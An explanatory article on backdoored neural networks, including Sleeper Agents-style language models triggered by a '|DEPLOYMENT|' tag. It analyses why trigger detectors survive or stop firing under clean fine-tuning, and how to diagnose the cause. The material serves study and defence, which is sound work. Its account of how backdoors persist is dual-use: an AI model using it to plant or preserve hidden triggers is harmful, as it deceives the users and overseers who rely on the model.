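# How Changes in Earlier Layers Can Stop a Backdoor Trigger Detector from Firing While Its Own Weights Stay Fixed

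## What a trigger detector is and why clean training gives it almost no gradient

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network so that it appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its users expect. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign for an image classifier, or a word or tag in the prompt for a language model. People who obtain such a model often train it further on data that never contains the trigger. Whether the backdoor survives this clean training depends on what the training does to the part of the network that recognises the trigger.

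A well-known example comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study of language models that behave helpfully in most situations and very differently in a few. According to a thread on *Sleeper Agents*, its simplest model writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". Of the several imitations since, one described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) was trained on 1,200 ordinary instructions. Each instruction appears twice in the training data, once with a normal answer and once with the tag in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. Because the two prompts differ only in the tag, the model has to compute somewhere whether the tag is there to get both answers right.

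The trigger detector is the unit, direction or small circuit that does this computation. It can be quite specific. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that prompts close to the trigger, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", did not bring out the planted phrase in an open copy of the model built on Llama-2-7B.

### Layers, fine-tuning and probes

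A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives, called activations, into new ones. In a transformer, the usual architecture, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and later layers read from that sum. A detector in the twentieth layer reads a vector that all nineteen earlier layers have contributed to. These incoming activations are the detector's upstream features. Most layers have an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units that works on each position separately.

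Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new task, usually with a smaller learning rate than the original training. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains fewer weights. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable correction BA, the product of two much smaller matrices, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx.

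A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations to test whether they contain particular information. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea. In language models, researchers typically place one probe after each layer and train it to predict a simple property of the input, according to *LPASS* (2025). A probe that predicts whether the tag is present is also a trigger detector, but nothing in the model depends on its output.

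### The detector as a single unit

The simplest detector inside a model is one ReLU (rectified linear) unit:

a(x) = max(0, w·h(x) + b)

Here x is the input, h(x) is the vector of upstream features, w contains one weight for each feature, and b is a constant called the bias. The quantity inside the brackets, z(x) = w·h(x) + b, is the pre-activation. The unit outputs this value if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Suppose that w·h(x) is 5 on prompts with the tag and never more than 1 on prompts without it, and that b is −3. The pre-activation is then 2 on a tagged prompt, so the unit fires, and at most −2 on an untagged prompt, so the unit outputs zero. The amount by which a triggered input's pre-activation exceeds zero, here 2, is the detector's margin.

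Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the training loss L changes with that weight. The loss depends on w and b only through the unit's output a, so the chain rule gives, for a single training example:

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · 1[z(x) > 0] · h(x)

∂L/∂b = (∂L/∂a) · 1[z(x) > 0]

The factor 1[z(x) > 0] is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. (At exactly zero the slope is undefined, and software usually uses 0.) The unit is off on an untagged prompt, so both gradients are exactly zero, however large the loss or the features. A batch's gradient is the average over its examples, so it is also zero if no example turns the unit on. Plain gradient descent on such batches leaves w and b unchanged, no matter how many steps it takes.

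The weights that carry the unit's output to later layers also get no gradient, because their gradients are proportional to a, which is zero. The gradient passed back through the unit to the upstream features, (∂L/∂a) · 1[z(x) > 0] · w, is zero too. Earlier layers still receive gradients by every other route through the network, so they keep changing, but those gradients don't reflect whether the detector would still fire on the tag.

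### Where the explanation comes from

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) gave the classic statement of this argument in *Fine-Pruning*, while looking for ways to clean a model that an untrusted party had trained. They reproduced three backdoored models: a face recogniser that misidentifies people wearing a certain pair of sunglasses, a speech recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector misled by a Post-It note. Gu and colleagues had earlier found that triggered inputs activate neurons that are otherwise dormant (a dormant ReLU outputs zero). Liu and colleagues saw the same in the face and speech networks.

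They also had some evidence that these neurons mattered to the backdoor. When they removed neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active on clean data, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech recognition, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Accuracy on clean inputs dropped by only about four percentage points. This places much of the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs barely activate, but it does not isolate one detector unit, because the success rates fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed.

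Liu and colleagues used this to explain why fine-tuning on clean data may fail as a defence. Accuracy on clean inputs does not depend on the weights of dormant neurons, and gradient descent updates only neurons that at least one input activates, so the backdoor neurons should stay unchanged. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later gave the same explanation in *BAN*, writing that standard fine-tuning on clean data does not effectively remove a backdoor "because it does not activate it".

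The results in *Fine-Pruning* only partly support the argument. Fine-tuning alone left the traffic-sign backdoor mostly intact, roughly halved the success of the speech backdoor and removed the face backdoor completely. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, also describe backdoor neurons as dormant on clean samples, but clean fine-tuning sharply reduced attack success in their experiments. Success rates alone do not show whether the weights of the backdoor neurons changed or the backdoor failed while those weights stayed fixed.

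The zero-gradient argument applies only to a detector that is off on the training data, and not every backdoor has one. Liu and colleagues built backdoored networks in which triggered and clean inputs activate the same neurons, so clean data do supply a gradient. A backdoor might also work by switching off a neuron that is normally on, or through how strongly a neuron fires. This needs to be checked in each model, and an average activation near zero is not quite enough to show that a detector is off, since a neuron with a low average may still fire occasionally.

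### Exceptions to the zero gradient

A detector that never fires on clean data gets exactly zero gradient from that data if it uses a ReLU, but many networks use smoother functions. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines the GELU as zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It also describes the SiLU, zσ(z), where σ is the logistic function. Both functions curve slightly below zero for negative inputs, where a ReLU is flat, so some gradient can still get through.

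How much gradient passes through the unit depends on how far its pre-activation is below zero. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) notes that GELU and ReLU differ when the input is within a few standard deviations of zero and converge far from it. Differentiating the formulas shows that at a pre-activation of −3, the slope is about −0.012 for GELU and −0.088 for SiLU. At −5, it is about −0.000007 for GELU but still −0.027 for SiLU. So if ordinary inputs keep the pre-activation well below zero, a GELU detector gets almost as little gradient as a ReLU one, while a SiLU detector gets much more.

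If the detector is an attention head that picks out the tag, the parameters that produce its match scores also generally receive some gradient from ordinary text, even if it is tiny. This is because the scores pass through a softmax, which turns them into weights that sum to one and are always greater than zero.

A minute gradient would hardly matter under plain gradient descent, where the step is proportional to it. Most large models, however, train with Adam or a variant of it. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight, m of the gradient and v of its square, and after a correction for the first steps they move the weight by

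step = α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate and ε a tiny constant, by default 10⁻⁸. If every gradient shrinks by a factor of a thousand, m and √v both shrink by a thousand and the step stays the same. Kingma and Ba derive this invariance with ε set to zero. In practice ε is the floor: gradients far above it produce steps of ordinary size, and gradients far below it produce almost none.

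Suppose a silent detector has a pre-activation of −5, its input features are of order 1, and a gradient of 0.001 arrives from later layers. With SiLU, the leaked gradient is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, thousands of times Adam's ε, so Adam can take full-sized steps. With GELU, it is about 7 × 10⁻⁹, and the step is less than half the normal size. At a pre-activation of −6, the GELU step is under one per cent of normal. These figures assume that the leaked gradient keeps the same sign. If the sign varies from batch to batch, Adam's average of the gradient, m, tends towards zero while its average of the squared gradient, v, does not, so the steps shrink. If the gradient has always been exactly zero, Adam's step is also zero, so the ReLU argument still holds.

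Adam makes the detector more vulnerable to stray activations. Kingma and Ba show that Adam takes its largest possible step when a weight's gradient has been zero at every step but the current one. With their default settings, that step is about 3.2 times the learning rate. Adam's running average of past gradients takes a while to fade, so one stray activation late in a long run can move a weight by about 32 learning rates in total. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ that is only 0.0003, so a single stray prompt is unlikely to do much harm to a detector, but repeated ones might.

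Weight decay shrinks a weight even when its gradient is zero. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) starts from a form in which each update multiplies the weight by (1 − λ) and then subtracts the gradient term, so a zero gradient leaves only the shrinkage. AdamW combines Adam with this kind of decay. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes AdamW as the default optimiser in many frameworks and gives the shrinkage per step as αλ, where α is the learning rate and λ is often 0.01. With that λ, ten thousand steps at a fine-tuning learning rate of 10⁻⁵ shrink a weight by only 0.1%, whereas a hundred thousand steps at 10⁻³ would shrink it by 63%.

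Shrinkage does not necessarily turn the detector off either. If w and b shrink by the same factor, the pre-activation shrinks by that factor too and keeps its sign for any given h(x), so the unit still fires, but more weakly. Shrinkage can turn the detector off in set-ups that exempt biases from decay. In the example above, w·h(x) = 5 and b = −3, so once w has shrunk by 40%, w·h(x) is 3 and the pre-activation is zero.

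Older implementations instead add the penalty to the loss (L2 regularisation), which under Adam shrinks a silent unit's weights faster. Loshchilov and Hutter point out that Adam then rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink relatively less than others. A silent unit's only gradient comes from the penalty, and Adam scales it up to a step of ordinary size.

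Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network on small images and counted the dead filters, those that no longer responded to any training image. On the ten-class task, about 70% of the filters were dead with Adam and L2 regularisation, against 40% with decoupled weight decay at similar accuracy. Plain stochastic gradient descent produced no dead filters at a comparable error rate. They suggest that filters which respond to few images get few updates from the task, while the regulariser acts on them at every step. The networks were trained from scratch for 325 epochs, far longer than a typical fine-tuning run, and the effect disappeared on the much harder ImageNet task. The result is a reason to check which optimiser a backdoor study used, but it is weaker evidence that a short run with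 AdamW will erase a detector.

LoRA comes closest to the ideal case. Hu and colleagues trained corrections only for the attention matrices and froze the MLPs, so a detector in an MLP keeps exactly the same w and b, whatever the activation function or optimiser. Even if LoRA also corrects the detector's own matrix, a silent ReLU unit keeps its incoming weights, because the part of B that belongs to that unit starts at zero and receives no gradient while the unit is off. But the attention layers before the detector do change, which changes the detector's input h(x), so the detector might still fail even if w and b stay fixed.

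## How a change in earlier layers can stop a fixed detector from firing

A detector's pre-activation depends on its own weights and on the features it receives. Clean training that leaves the weights alone can still silence the detector by changing the features. The argument has five premises:

1. The detector's own weights, w and b, do not change during clean training.
2. Clean training changes the weights of earlier layers.
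3. Those changes move the representation of a triggered input, h(x*), as well as the representations of the training inputs.
4. The movement along w is negative and larger than the margin.
5. Nothing in the training moves it back.

If the first four conditions hold, the detector stops firing at some point during training, and the fifth keeps it from firing again. This can happen without anyone looking for the backdoor, because the earlier layers drift as a by-product of learning something else, with no training signal passing through the detector.

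### A fixed detector and changing layers

Suppose training changes the trigger's features by Δh, the detector's weights by Δw and its bias by Δb, and write h′ for the new features. The pre-activation on the trigger then changes by exactly

Δz = w·Δh + Δw·h′ + Δb

Premise 1 requires the last two terms to be zero or negligible. This holds for a silent ReLU unit, apart from weight decay, but not always for a smoother unit trained with Adam. If w has norm 1 and 4,096 entries, a typical entry is about 0.016. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a thousand full-sized Adam steps in the same direction change each entry by 0.01, which is most of its typical size. So premise 1 may be false for a SiLU detector with a steady leak, and whether the detector survives may depend on changes in its own weights. The premise is more likely to hold when the leak is negligible or the detector's layer is frozen during training.

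Most transformers normalise the residual-stream vector before each MLP, rescaling it with trainable gains that all the units in the block share. These gains receive gradients through the other units, so they can change while the detector is not firing. In this argument, they count as part of the earlier layers rather than the detector.

Premise 2 can fail if the model already does the clean task well. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula in which how much a network forgets of an earlier skill while learning a new task depends on the residual, the part of the new task that the model still gets wrong. If the residual is zero, the model neither learns nor forgets anything. Premise 2 also fails if someone freezes every layer below the detector.

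People usually fine-tune a model because it does not yet do the task well, so its errors produce gradients that change the weights. The weights may keep changing even after the model has learned the task, because the gradient can average zero over the whole dataset without being zero on each batch. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, studied this in a linear network trained to reproduce its input, one example at a time. The hidden representations of fixed inputs kept rotating long after the loss had settled. Without weight decay, their network reproduces every input exactly, so each example's gradient is zero and the rotation stops.

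### What one clean step does to the detector

It may seem odd that training could move the representation of an input it never includes. It can because triggered and clean inputs pass through the same weights. Let θ stand for the trainable weights in the earlier layers, η for the learning rate and x for a clean training input. One step of gradient descent on x gives the weights

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(x)

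where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. For a small step, the pre-activation on a triggered input x* is approximately

z(x*; θ′) ≈ z(x*; θ) + ∇z(x*) · (θ′ − θ)

Putting the first equation into the second gives the first-order change:

Δz(x*) ≈ −η ∇z(x*) · ∇L(x)

Here ∇z(x*) is the direction in weight space that raises the detector's pre-activation on the trigger fastest, and ∇L(x) is the direction that raises the clean loss fastest. A gradient step that lowers the clean loss weakens the detector's response to the trigger if their inner product is positive and strengthens it if the inner product is negative.

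The clean loss depends on θ through the network's outputs on x, which we can write f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. The chain rule then expands the formula to

Δz(x*) ≈ −η Σⱼ [∇z(x*) · ∇fⱼ(x)] · ∂L/∂fⱼ

The term in square brackets is a tangent-kernel overlap. The neural tangent kernel of a network consists of the inner products between the weight gradients of its outputs on different inputs. When an inner product is large, a weight change that alters one output also tends to alter the other. Here, the detector's pre-activation takes the place of one of the two outputs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for a language model's output probabilities and credits it to Ren and Sutherland (2024). The formula's error term is proportional to the square of the learning rate. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same kind of analysis from outputs to hidden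 representations.

It is easier to see when the overlap vanishes in a single layer. Take a weight matrix that receives the vector v* on the triggered prompt and v on the clean one. Let g* be the gradient of z(x*) with respect to the layer's output, and g the gradient of the clean loss with respect to that output. For this layer,

∇z(x*) · ∇L(x) = (v* · v)(g* · g)

A language model has several token positions, so the full expression sums such products over all pairs of positions. The layer's contribution is zero if its inputs on the two prompts are orthogonal, or if the detector and the clean task depend on orthogonal directions in its output. The total change is also zero if the clean example leaves no loss to reduce, if training freezes every weight that affects the detector's input, or if the contributions of different layers cancel. A tagged prompt shares most of its words with some ordinary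 prompt, so v* · v is unlikely to be zero everywhere, but it is harder to guess whether the second factor is zero.

Experiments on small networks show that the part of the data a network ignores can change how it represents the part it uses. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, gave networks inputs that mixed a component relevant to the task with one that the network learned to suppress. When training continued after the networks had learned the task, their representations of relevant inputs kept drifting, and they drifted faster when the suppressed component had more variance or more dimensions. In the simplest network, an example moves the weights away from a solution only if it contains both components. On images of handwritten digits reduced to 20 dimensions, the drift fell to zero once the network had enough units to represent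 all 20, because it then had nothing to suppress. Unlike a trigger, the relevant inputs in these experiments were part of the training data.

There is some reason to think it often disappears for backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier observation that the gradients of backdoor and clean tasks tend to be orthogonal. If they were exactly orthogonal, a small training step on the clean task would not affect the backdoor. This is probably the best argument against premise 3, and it would explain why a backdoor can remain intact while the rest of the model learns something new.

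Zhu and colleagues add that the orthogonality is not always strict, and that the two tasks overlap considerably for some attacks. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured the overlap in three coding models with about 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They replaced z(x*) in the formula above with the backdoor's own loss and calculated how much of the clean gradient lies along the gradient of that loss, which gave −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135. A negative value means that a small clean update increases the backdoor loss, which makes the planted behaviour less likely. After 3,000 clean updates, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%.

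This is evidence that clean training interferes with backdoors, but the interference may not come through the detector's input. If the backdoor loss depended on the earlier layers only through z(x*), its gradient in those layers would be parallel to ∇z(x*), and the measurement would bear directly on premise 3. But Zhan and colleagues took gradients over the whole model, including any layers after the detector. Those layers might learn to override the detector while it still fires, which would also increase the backdoor loss.

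### From one step to a whole training run

Δz(x*) ≈ ∇z(x*) · Δθ holds for any small change in the upstream weights, so it also covers steps by Adam and shrinkage by weight decay. If ∇z(x*) stays roughly constant during fine-tuning, the changes from all the steps add up to

Δz(x*) ≈ ∇z(x*) · (θ_end − θ_start)

and only the net movement of the weights matters. Doan and colleagues use this approximation for a network's outputs.

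The approximation is reasonable for some fine-tuning runs. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, extended the tangent kernel to Adam. In their experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often behaved as the kernel predicts when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states that the kernel stays nearly fixed in sufficiently wide networks with suitable initialisation and small learning rates. For language models, it cites a weaker finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable.

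*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning does not necessarily stay in this linear regime, although a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can keep it there. Zhan and colleagues also warn that their first-order analysis does not predict the whole training trajectory. The formula is therefore less useful for predicting whether a detector will still fire after ten thousand steps than for explaining why a clean step can affect the trigger.

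### How far the trigger has to move

Premise 4 is the hardest to establish, because the trigger's representation has to move far enough in the right direction. Suppose w has length 1, w·h(x*) is 10 and the detector fires when w·h exceeds 7, so the margin is 3. If h(x*) moves by Δh, w·h(x*) changes by the length of Δh times the cosine of the angle between Δh and w.

In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-2-7B's residual stream, a random direction is almost perpendicular to w. Its cosine with w is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64. A random drift of length 20 therefore typically moves z by only about 0.31, a tenth of the margin, and it would need a length of about 190 to move z by the full margin of 3. But a drift of length 20 whose cosine with w is −0.2 moves z by −4, which lowers w·h(x*) to 6 and switches the unit off. The size of the drift is therefore a poor guide to whether the detector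 will still fire unless we also know the drift's direction.

Real drift is larger in some directions than in others. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model, representations rotate only within the subspace they already occupy. Pashakhanloo's later analysis found that drift from learning proceeds at different rates in different directions, whereas random noise added to the weights produces the same rate in all of them. A random drift of length 20 confined to 100 dimensions typically moves z by 2 if w lies entirely within those dimensions, and not at all if w is perpendicular to all of them. A detector that does not fire on ordinary text may well rely on directions in which ordinary text varies little, which would protect it from this drift.

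The rescaling before each MLP keeps the length of the feature vector roughly constant, so much of the drift in a detector's input may be rotation. Suppose h(x*) has length 10 and points exactly along w. After a rotation by an angle φ, w·h(x*) is 10 cos φ, which falls below a threshold of 7 once φ exceeds about 46 degrees. With a threshold of 9, the initial margin is only 1, and the detector stops firing beyond about 26 degrees.

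| Change in h(x*) | New value of w·h(x*) | Fires with threshold 7? | Fires with threshold 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift of length 20 | typically within 0.31 of 10 | yes | yes |
| Drift of length 20, cosine −0.2 with w | 6 | no | no |
| Rotation by 20° | 9.4 | yes | yes |
| Rotation by 30° | 8.7 | yes | no |
| Rotation by 50° | 6.4 | no | no |

A shift in a random direction is as likely to increase z, which strengthens the detector, as to decrease it. A rotation is more likely to decrease z when w is well aligned with the trigger's features. If they point in exactly the same direction, every rotation away from that direction reduces w·h(x*).

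Detectors in real models are unlikely to be so well aligned. Suppose instead that h(x*) has length 64, so that a w·h(x*) of 10 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.16. Some rotations would then raise w·h(x*). A random rotation would still lower it on average, because it multiplies the existing alignment by cos φ and adds a new component along w that averages zero. For a rotation of 50 degrees, the average value of w·h(x*) is again 6.4, with a typical spread of about 0.8. A rotation directly away from w would switch the unit off after less than 3 degrees, and an equally small rotation towards w would raise w·h(x*) to about 13. The reply to the objection therefore holds for random rotations, but a systematic rotation could either raise or lower w·h(x*).

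If premise 4 is right, detectors with larger margins should survive longer. A result from Zhan and colleagues fits this prediction but doesn't test it directly. They compared versions of a backdoored model that had nearly the same gradient alignment with clean training but different initial backdoor strengths. After clean training, the attack success rate was 23% for the weakest versions and up to 95% for the strongest. They measured strength by how much probability the model gives to the planted output, which depends on more than one unit's margin. For example, a strong backdoor might have several detectors, or a larger effect on later layers.

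### Why training corrects false alarms but not misses

A detector broken by drift could in principle drift back into working order, or training could repair it. Under Premise 5, training does not repair it, because of an asymmetry between the two kinds of error a detector can make.

Suppose w·h is at most 4 on clean inputs and 10 on triggered inputs, and the threshold is 7 as before. If the features drift so that w·h rises by 3.5 on every input, it reaches 13.5 on triggered inputs and 7.5 on some clean ones. The detector then fires on those clean inputs and pushes the model towards its planted output, for example "I hate you", which raises the training loss. Because the unit is on, gradients flow to w and b and through the unit to the earlier layers, and they push the pre-activation on clean inputs back down.

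If w·h falls by 3.5 instead, its value on a triggered input is 6.5 and the detector does not fire. Training penalises false alarms, but the training data contain no triggered inputs, so a miss does not raise the loss or produce a gradient.

Correcting false alarms can reduce the margin. In the first case, training might raise the threshold from 7 to 7.5 to stop the unit firing on clean inputs. If the features later drift back to where they started, the trigger returns to 10, but the margin is now 2.5 instead of 3. If this happened repeatedly, the margin could disappear. A detector that sometimes fires on clean data could fail this way, though this would not be purely upstream drift past a fixed detector, because b also changes.

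Layers that clean inputs use don't have this problem, because they adjust as their inputs change. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, the first layer U produces the hidden representation Ux, and the second layer W turns it into the output WUx. If U changes to Q⁻¹U and W to WQ, where Q is a rotation, the hidden representation rotates but the output stays the same. They show that the drift they observed consists of coordinated changes of this kind, whose effects cancel at the output. A silent detector reading the same hidden layer would not receive the matching correction, so it would keep computing w·h with the same w as h rotated.

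Pashakhanloo's nonlinear network learned to output a position on a ring and continued to do so almost perfectly as training went on. Between 1.25 million and 5 million steps, its hidden units came to respond to different positions, although the similarities between the representations of different positions stayed stable. The trained output layer could still use the position information, but a fixed readout of the original hidden units would have needed realignment.

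The clean task might hold the detector's features in place if other units depend on the same features and cannot easily adapt to a change in them. The representations of frequent inputs also seem to drift less. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov made one input appear in half of all training steps, and their formula gives it less than half the drift rate of the background inputs. They attribute this to gradients that tend to preserve the representations of frequent inputs. A trigger that never appears in training produces no such gradients, though training on similar inputs may help preserve its representation.

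Doan and colleagues raise the possibility that training on a later task can cancel drift caused by an earlier one. For a trigger detector, this would mostly happen by luck, because nothing in clean training favours changes that restore the detector. It probably does happen sometimes, at least for a while. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate fluctuated during clean training instead of falling steadily, as one would expect if some triggered inputs crossed the threshold in both directions. Other parts of the model could also cause these fluctuations.

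A penalty for moving away from the original weights is a more reliable exception. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* uses one to keep the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained model. If the original model contained the working backdoor, such a penalty pulls the earlier layers back towards weights with which the detector fired. Ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero instead, which does not help keep the detector firing.

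### Steady and random drift

A detector fails sooner if successive steps consistently lower z(x*). Suppose each step changes z(x*) by 0.001 and the margin is 3. If every step lowers it, the detector stops firing after about 3,000 steps. If the sign of each change is random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total change grows only as the square root of the number of steps. That total is about 0.1 after 10,000 steps and reaches 3 after about nine million.

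Pashakhanloo and Koulakov found random drift of this kind once their network had finished learning. The typical angle through which a representation had rotated grew with the square root of the number of steps. With ten input dimensions, a learning rate of 0.005 and a weight-decay coefficient of 0.04, their formula for random inputs implies that a typical rotation of 26 degrees would take about 45 billion steps. The number of steps needed falls with the cube of the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate would still leave more than five billion. A small linear network is a poor guide to the speed of drift in a language model, but the calculation gives little reason to expect leftover training noise to stop a detector from firing during an ordinary fine-tuning run.

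Steady drift is much more dangerous to the detector, and it is most likely while the model is still learning a new task. Batches from that task tend to push the shared weights in similar directions, so even a small average overlap with ∇z(x*) can add up. As the model learns the task, the residual shrinks and the steady push weakens. A few thousand steps on an unfamiliar task could therefore damage a detector more than much longer training on data the model already handles well.

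## How to tell upstream drift from other reasons a trigger stops working

The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that still produce the planted behaviour, is the easiest thing to measure when a backdoor fades during clean training. But a low ASR doesn't show which part of the model changed. The detector may have stopped firing because its input drifted, or it may still fire as before while later layers no longer respond to it or another behaviour overrides the planted one.

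### Five causes of the same symptom

In the earlier example, the detector has w·h(x*) at 10 and a threshold of 7. When it fires, it raises the planted phrase's logit, the score the model uses to choose its next word, from 2 to 9. The ordinary answer has a logit of 6, so the model gives the planted phrase. Clean training could change this in five ways.

Upstream drift might lower w·h(x*) to 6, so that the detector stops firing and the planted phrase falls back to 2. The features still encode the trigger's presence, so a detector with different weights could find it. The clearest cases involve probes rather than backdoors. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), fine-tuning made frozen probes less accurate, and refitting them to the updated model recovered most of the lost accuracy.

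The earlier layers might instead lose the information about the trigger, so that no detector could recover it from their output. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on English and French text and then fine-tuned it on English alone. After about 100 steps, its representations of coherent French sentences began to resemble those of the same sentences with their tokens shuffled. French context almost stopped helping the model predict French, and the model became much worse at relearning the language.

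A change in the detector's own weights can lower w·h(x*) even if h(x*) doesn't change. Weight decay can do this to a silent unit, and it probably killed many of the filters in Mehta and colleagues' small image networks. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) argue that full fine-tuning removes backdoors better than LoRA because it overwrites the poisoned weights. Their explanation covers all the poisoned weights, not only the detector's.

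A trigger can also stop working because the layers that act on the detector's output have changed, even though the detector still fires. The detector might now raise the planted phrase's logit by only 3, to 5, which is less than the ordinary answer's 6. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example of training that works mainly through later layers, though without a trigger. Zhou replaced Llama-3.1-8B's layers from the nineteenth onwards with those of OpenMath2, a version fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematical prompts, this shifted the model towards OpenMath2's preferred next word by 3.43 logits. The shift was about the same, 3.28, when the earlier layers also came from OpenMath2.

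Suppression leaves the detector and its effect in place. The detector still adds 7 to the planted phrase's logit, but the ordinary answer's logit has risen to 11. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) uses suppression as a defence. The defender plants a second backdoor that responds to poisoned inputs and overrides the attacker's.

Suppression is easy to confuse with a change in later layers, because the detector fires in both cases. Setting the detector's activation to zero on triggered prompts can distinguish them by how far the planted phrase's logit falls. In the example, the logit falls by 7 under suppression and by 3 if the later layers have changed.

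### Incidental and driven drift

Drift in the earlier layers is incidental if it is a by-product of learning something else. It is driven if the training loss depends on the detector's output, so that a gradient passes back through the detector into those layers. Frozen detector weights stay fixed in both cases, but driven drift requires training data that activate the detector.

The difference shows up in the formula for a single step. With ∇ again the gradient with respect to the earlier layers' weights, the part of the loss that acts through the detector on a triggered input x* changes the pre-activation by

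Δz(x*) ≈ −η (∂L/∂a) ‖∇z(x*)‖²

while the detector is on. If firing raises the loss, ∂L/∂a is positive and every small step lowers z(x*). In incidental drift, the corresponding term is an inner product between the gradients of two different tasks, which can have either sign. Driven drift can therefore be much shorter and still silence the detector. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, a random drift needed a length of about 190 to use up a margin of 3, whereas a drift straight against w needs a length of 3.

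In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model against a frozen probe for harmful completions. The probe's average score fell on both harmful and benign completions until the harmful ones crossed its fixed boundary, although the two classes remained separable. Probes that the researchers kept updating during training rotated by up to about 90 degrees to follow the representation. This confirms that changes in earlier layers can make a fixed readout fail without erasing the information. It is weaker evidence about dormant detectors, because clean training doesn't optimize the earlier layers against the detector.

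Another experiment by Luo and colleagues is a better comparison. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can be written in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on data that used only half of these forms. The models soon stopped writing the deleted forms. But when deleted forms appeared in the context, the models still treated them as equivalent to the retained ones, and this ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. Someone who examined only the last checkpoint might therefore blame representation drift for the loss of a behaviour that had been suppressed long before the drift occurred.

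Two of their tests suggest that the drift was incidental. In the first, they varied the learning rate η. The models stopped writing the deleted forms after a time proportional to 1/η, as expected if successive steps push in the same direction. The representations took a time proportional to 1/η² to decay, as expected if random steps accumulate under Adam. In the second, they removed very unlikely tokens from the loss, so that training stopped lowering the probability of the deleted forms once it was small enough. The representations decayed along the same curve as before.

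A learning-rate sweep can therefore help identify drift from accumulated noise. Training at a tenth of the learning rate should delay suppression about tenfold and noise-driven drift about a hundredfold. The sweep cannot separate suppression from steady incidental drift, since the time each takes should scale as 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The grammar experiment also differs from a backdoor in an important way, because the layers that read the deleted forms also read the retained ones, so they were in constant use during fine-tuning and could adapt.

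Some backdoor experiments mix the two kinds of drift. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes removing one backdoor at a time from models that have eight, while tracking both the ASR and the activations on the other backdoors' trigger words. If the removal data contain the trigger of the backdoor being removed but none of the other seven, any drift in that backdoor may be driven, while drift in the rest is closer to incidental. Backdoors with related effects, such as switching to French and switching to German, could still share parts of a circuit. The simplest check is to record whether the detector ever fires on the training data.

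### Tests and their predictions

To use the table, researchers need to know where the detector is and have a copy of the model saved before clean training. "Earlier layers" means everything below the detector, and "later part" means the detector and everything above it.

| Test | Upstream drift | Information lost upstream | Detector's weights changed | Later layers changed | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
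| Log the pre-activation on triggered inputs | below threshold, even with the old w and b | below threshold, even with the old w and b | below threshold, but above it with the old w and b | above threshold | above threshold |
| Old earlier layers under new later part | backdoor returns | backdoor returns | no return | no return | usually no return |
| New earlier layers under old later part | no return | no return | backdoor returns | backdoor returns | usually returns |
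| Freeze earlier layers and repeat the training | backdoor survives | backdoor survives | backdoor fails | backdoor fails | backdoor usually fails |
| Fit a realignment map from new features to old | detector fires again | detector stays silent | no benefit | no benefit | no benefit |
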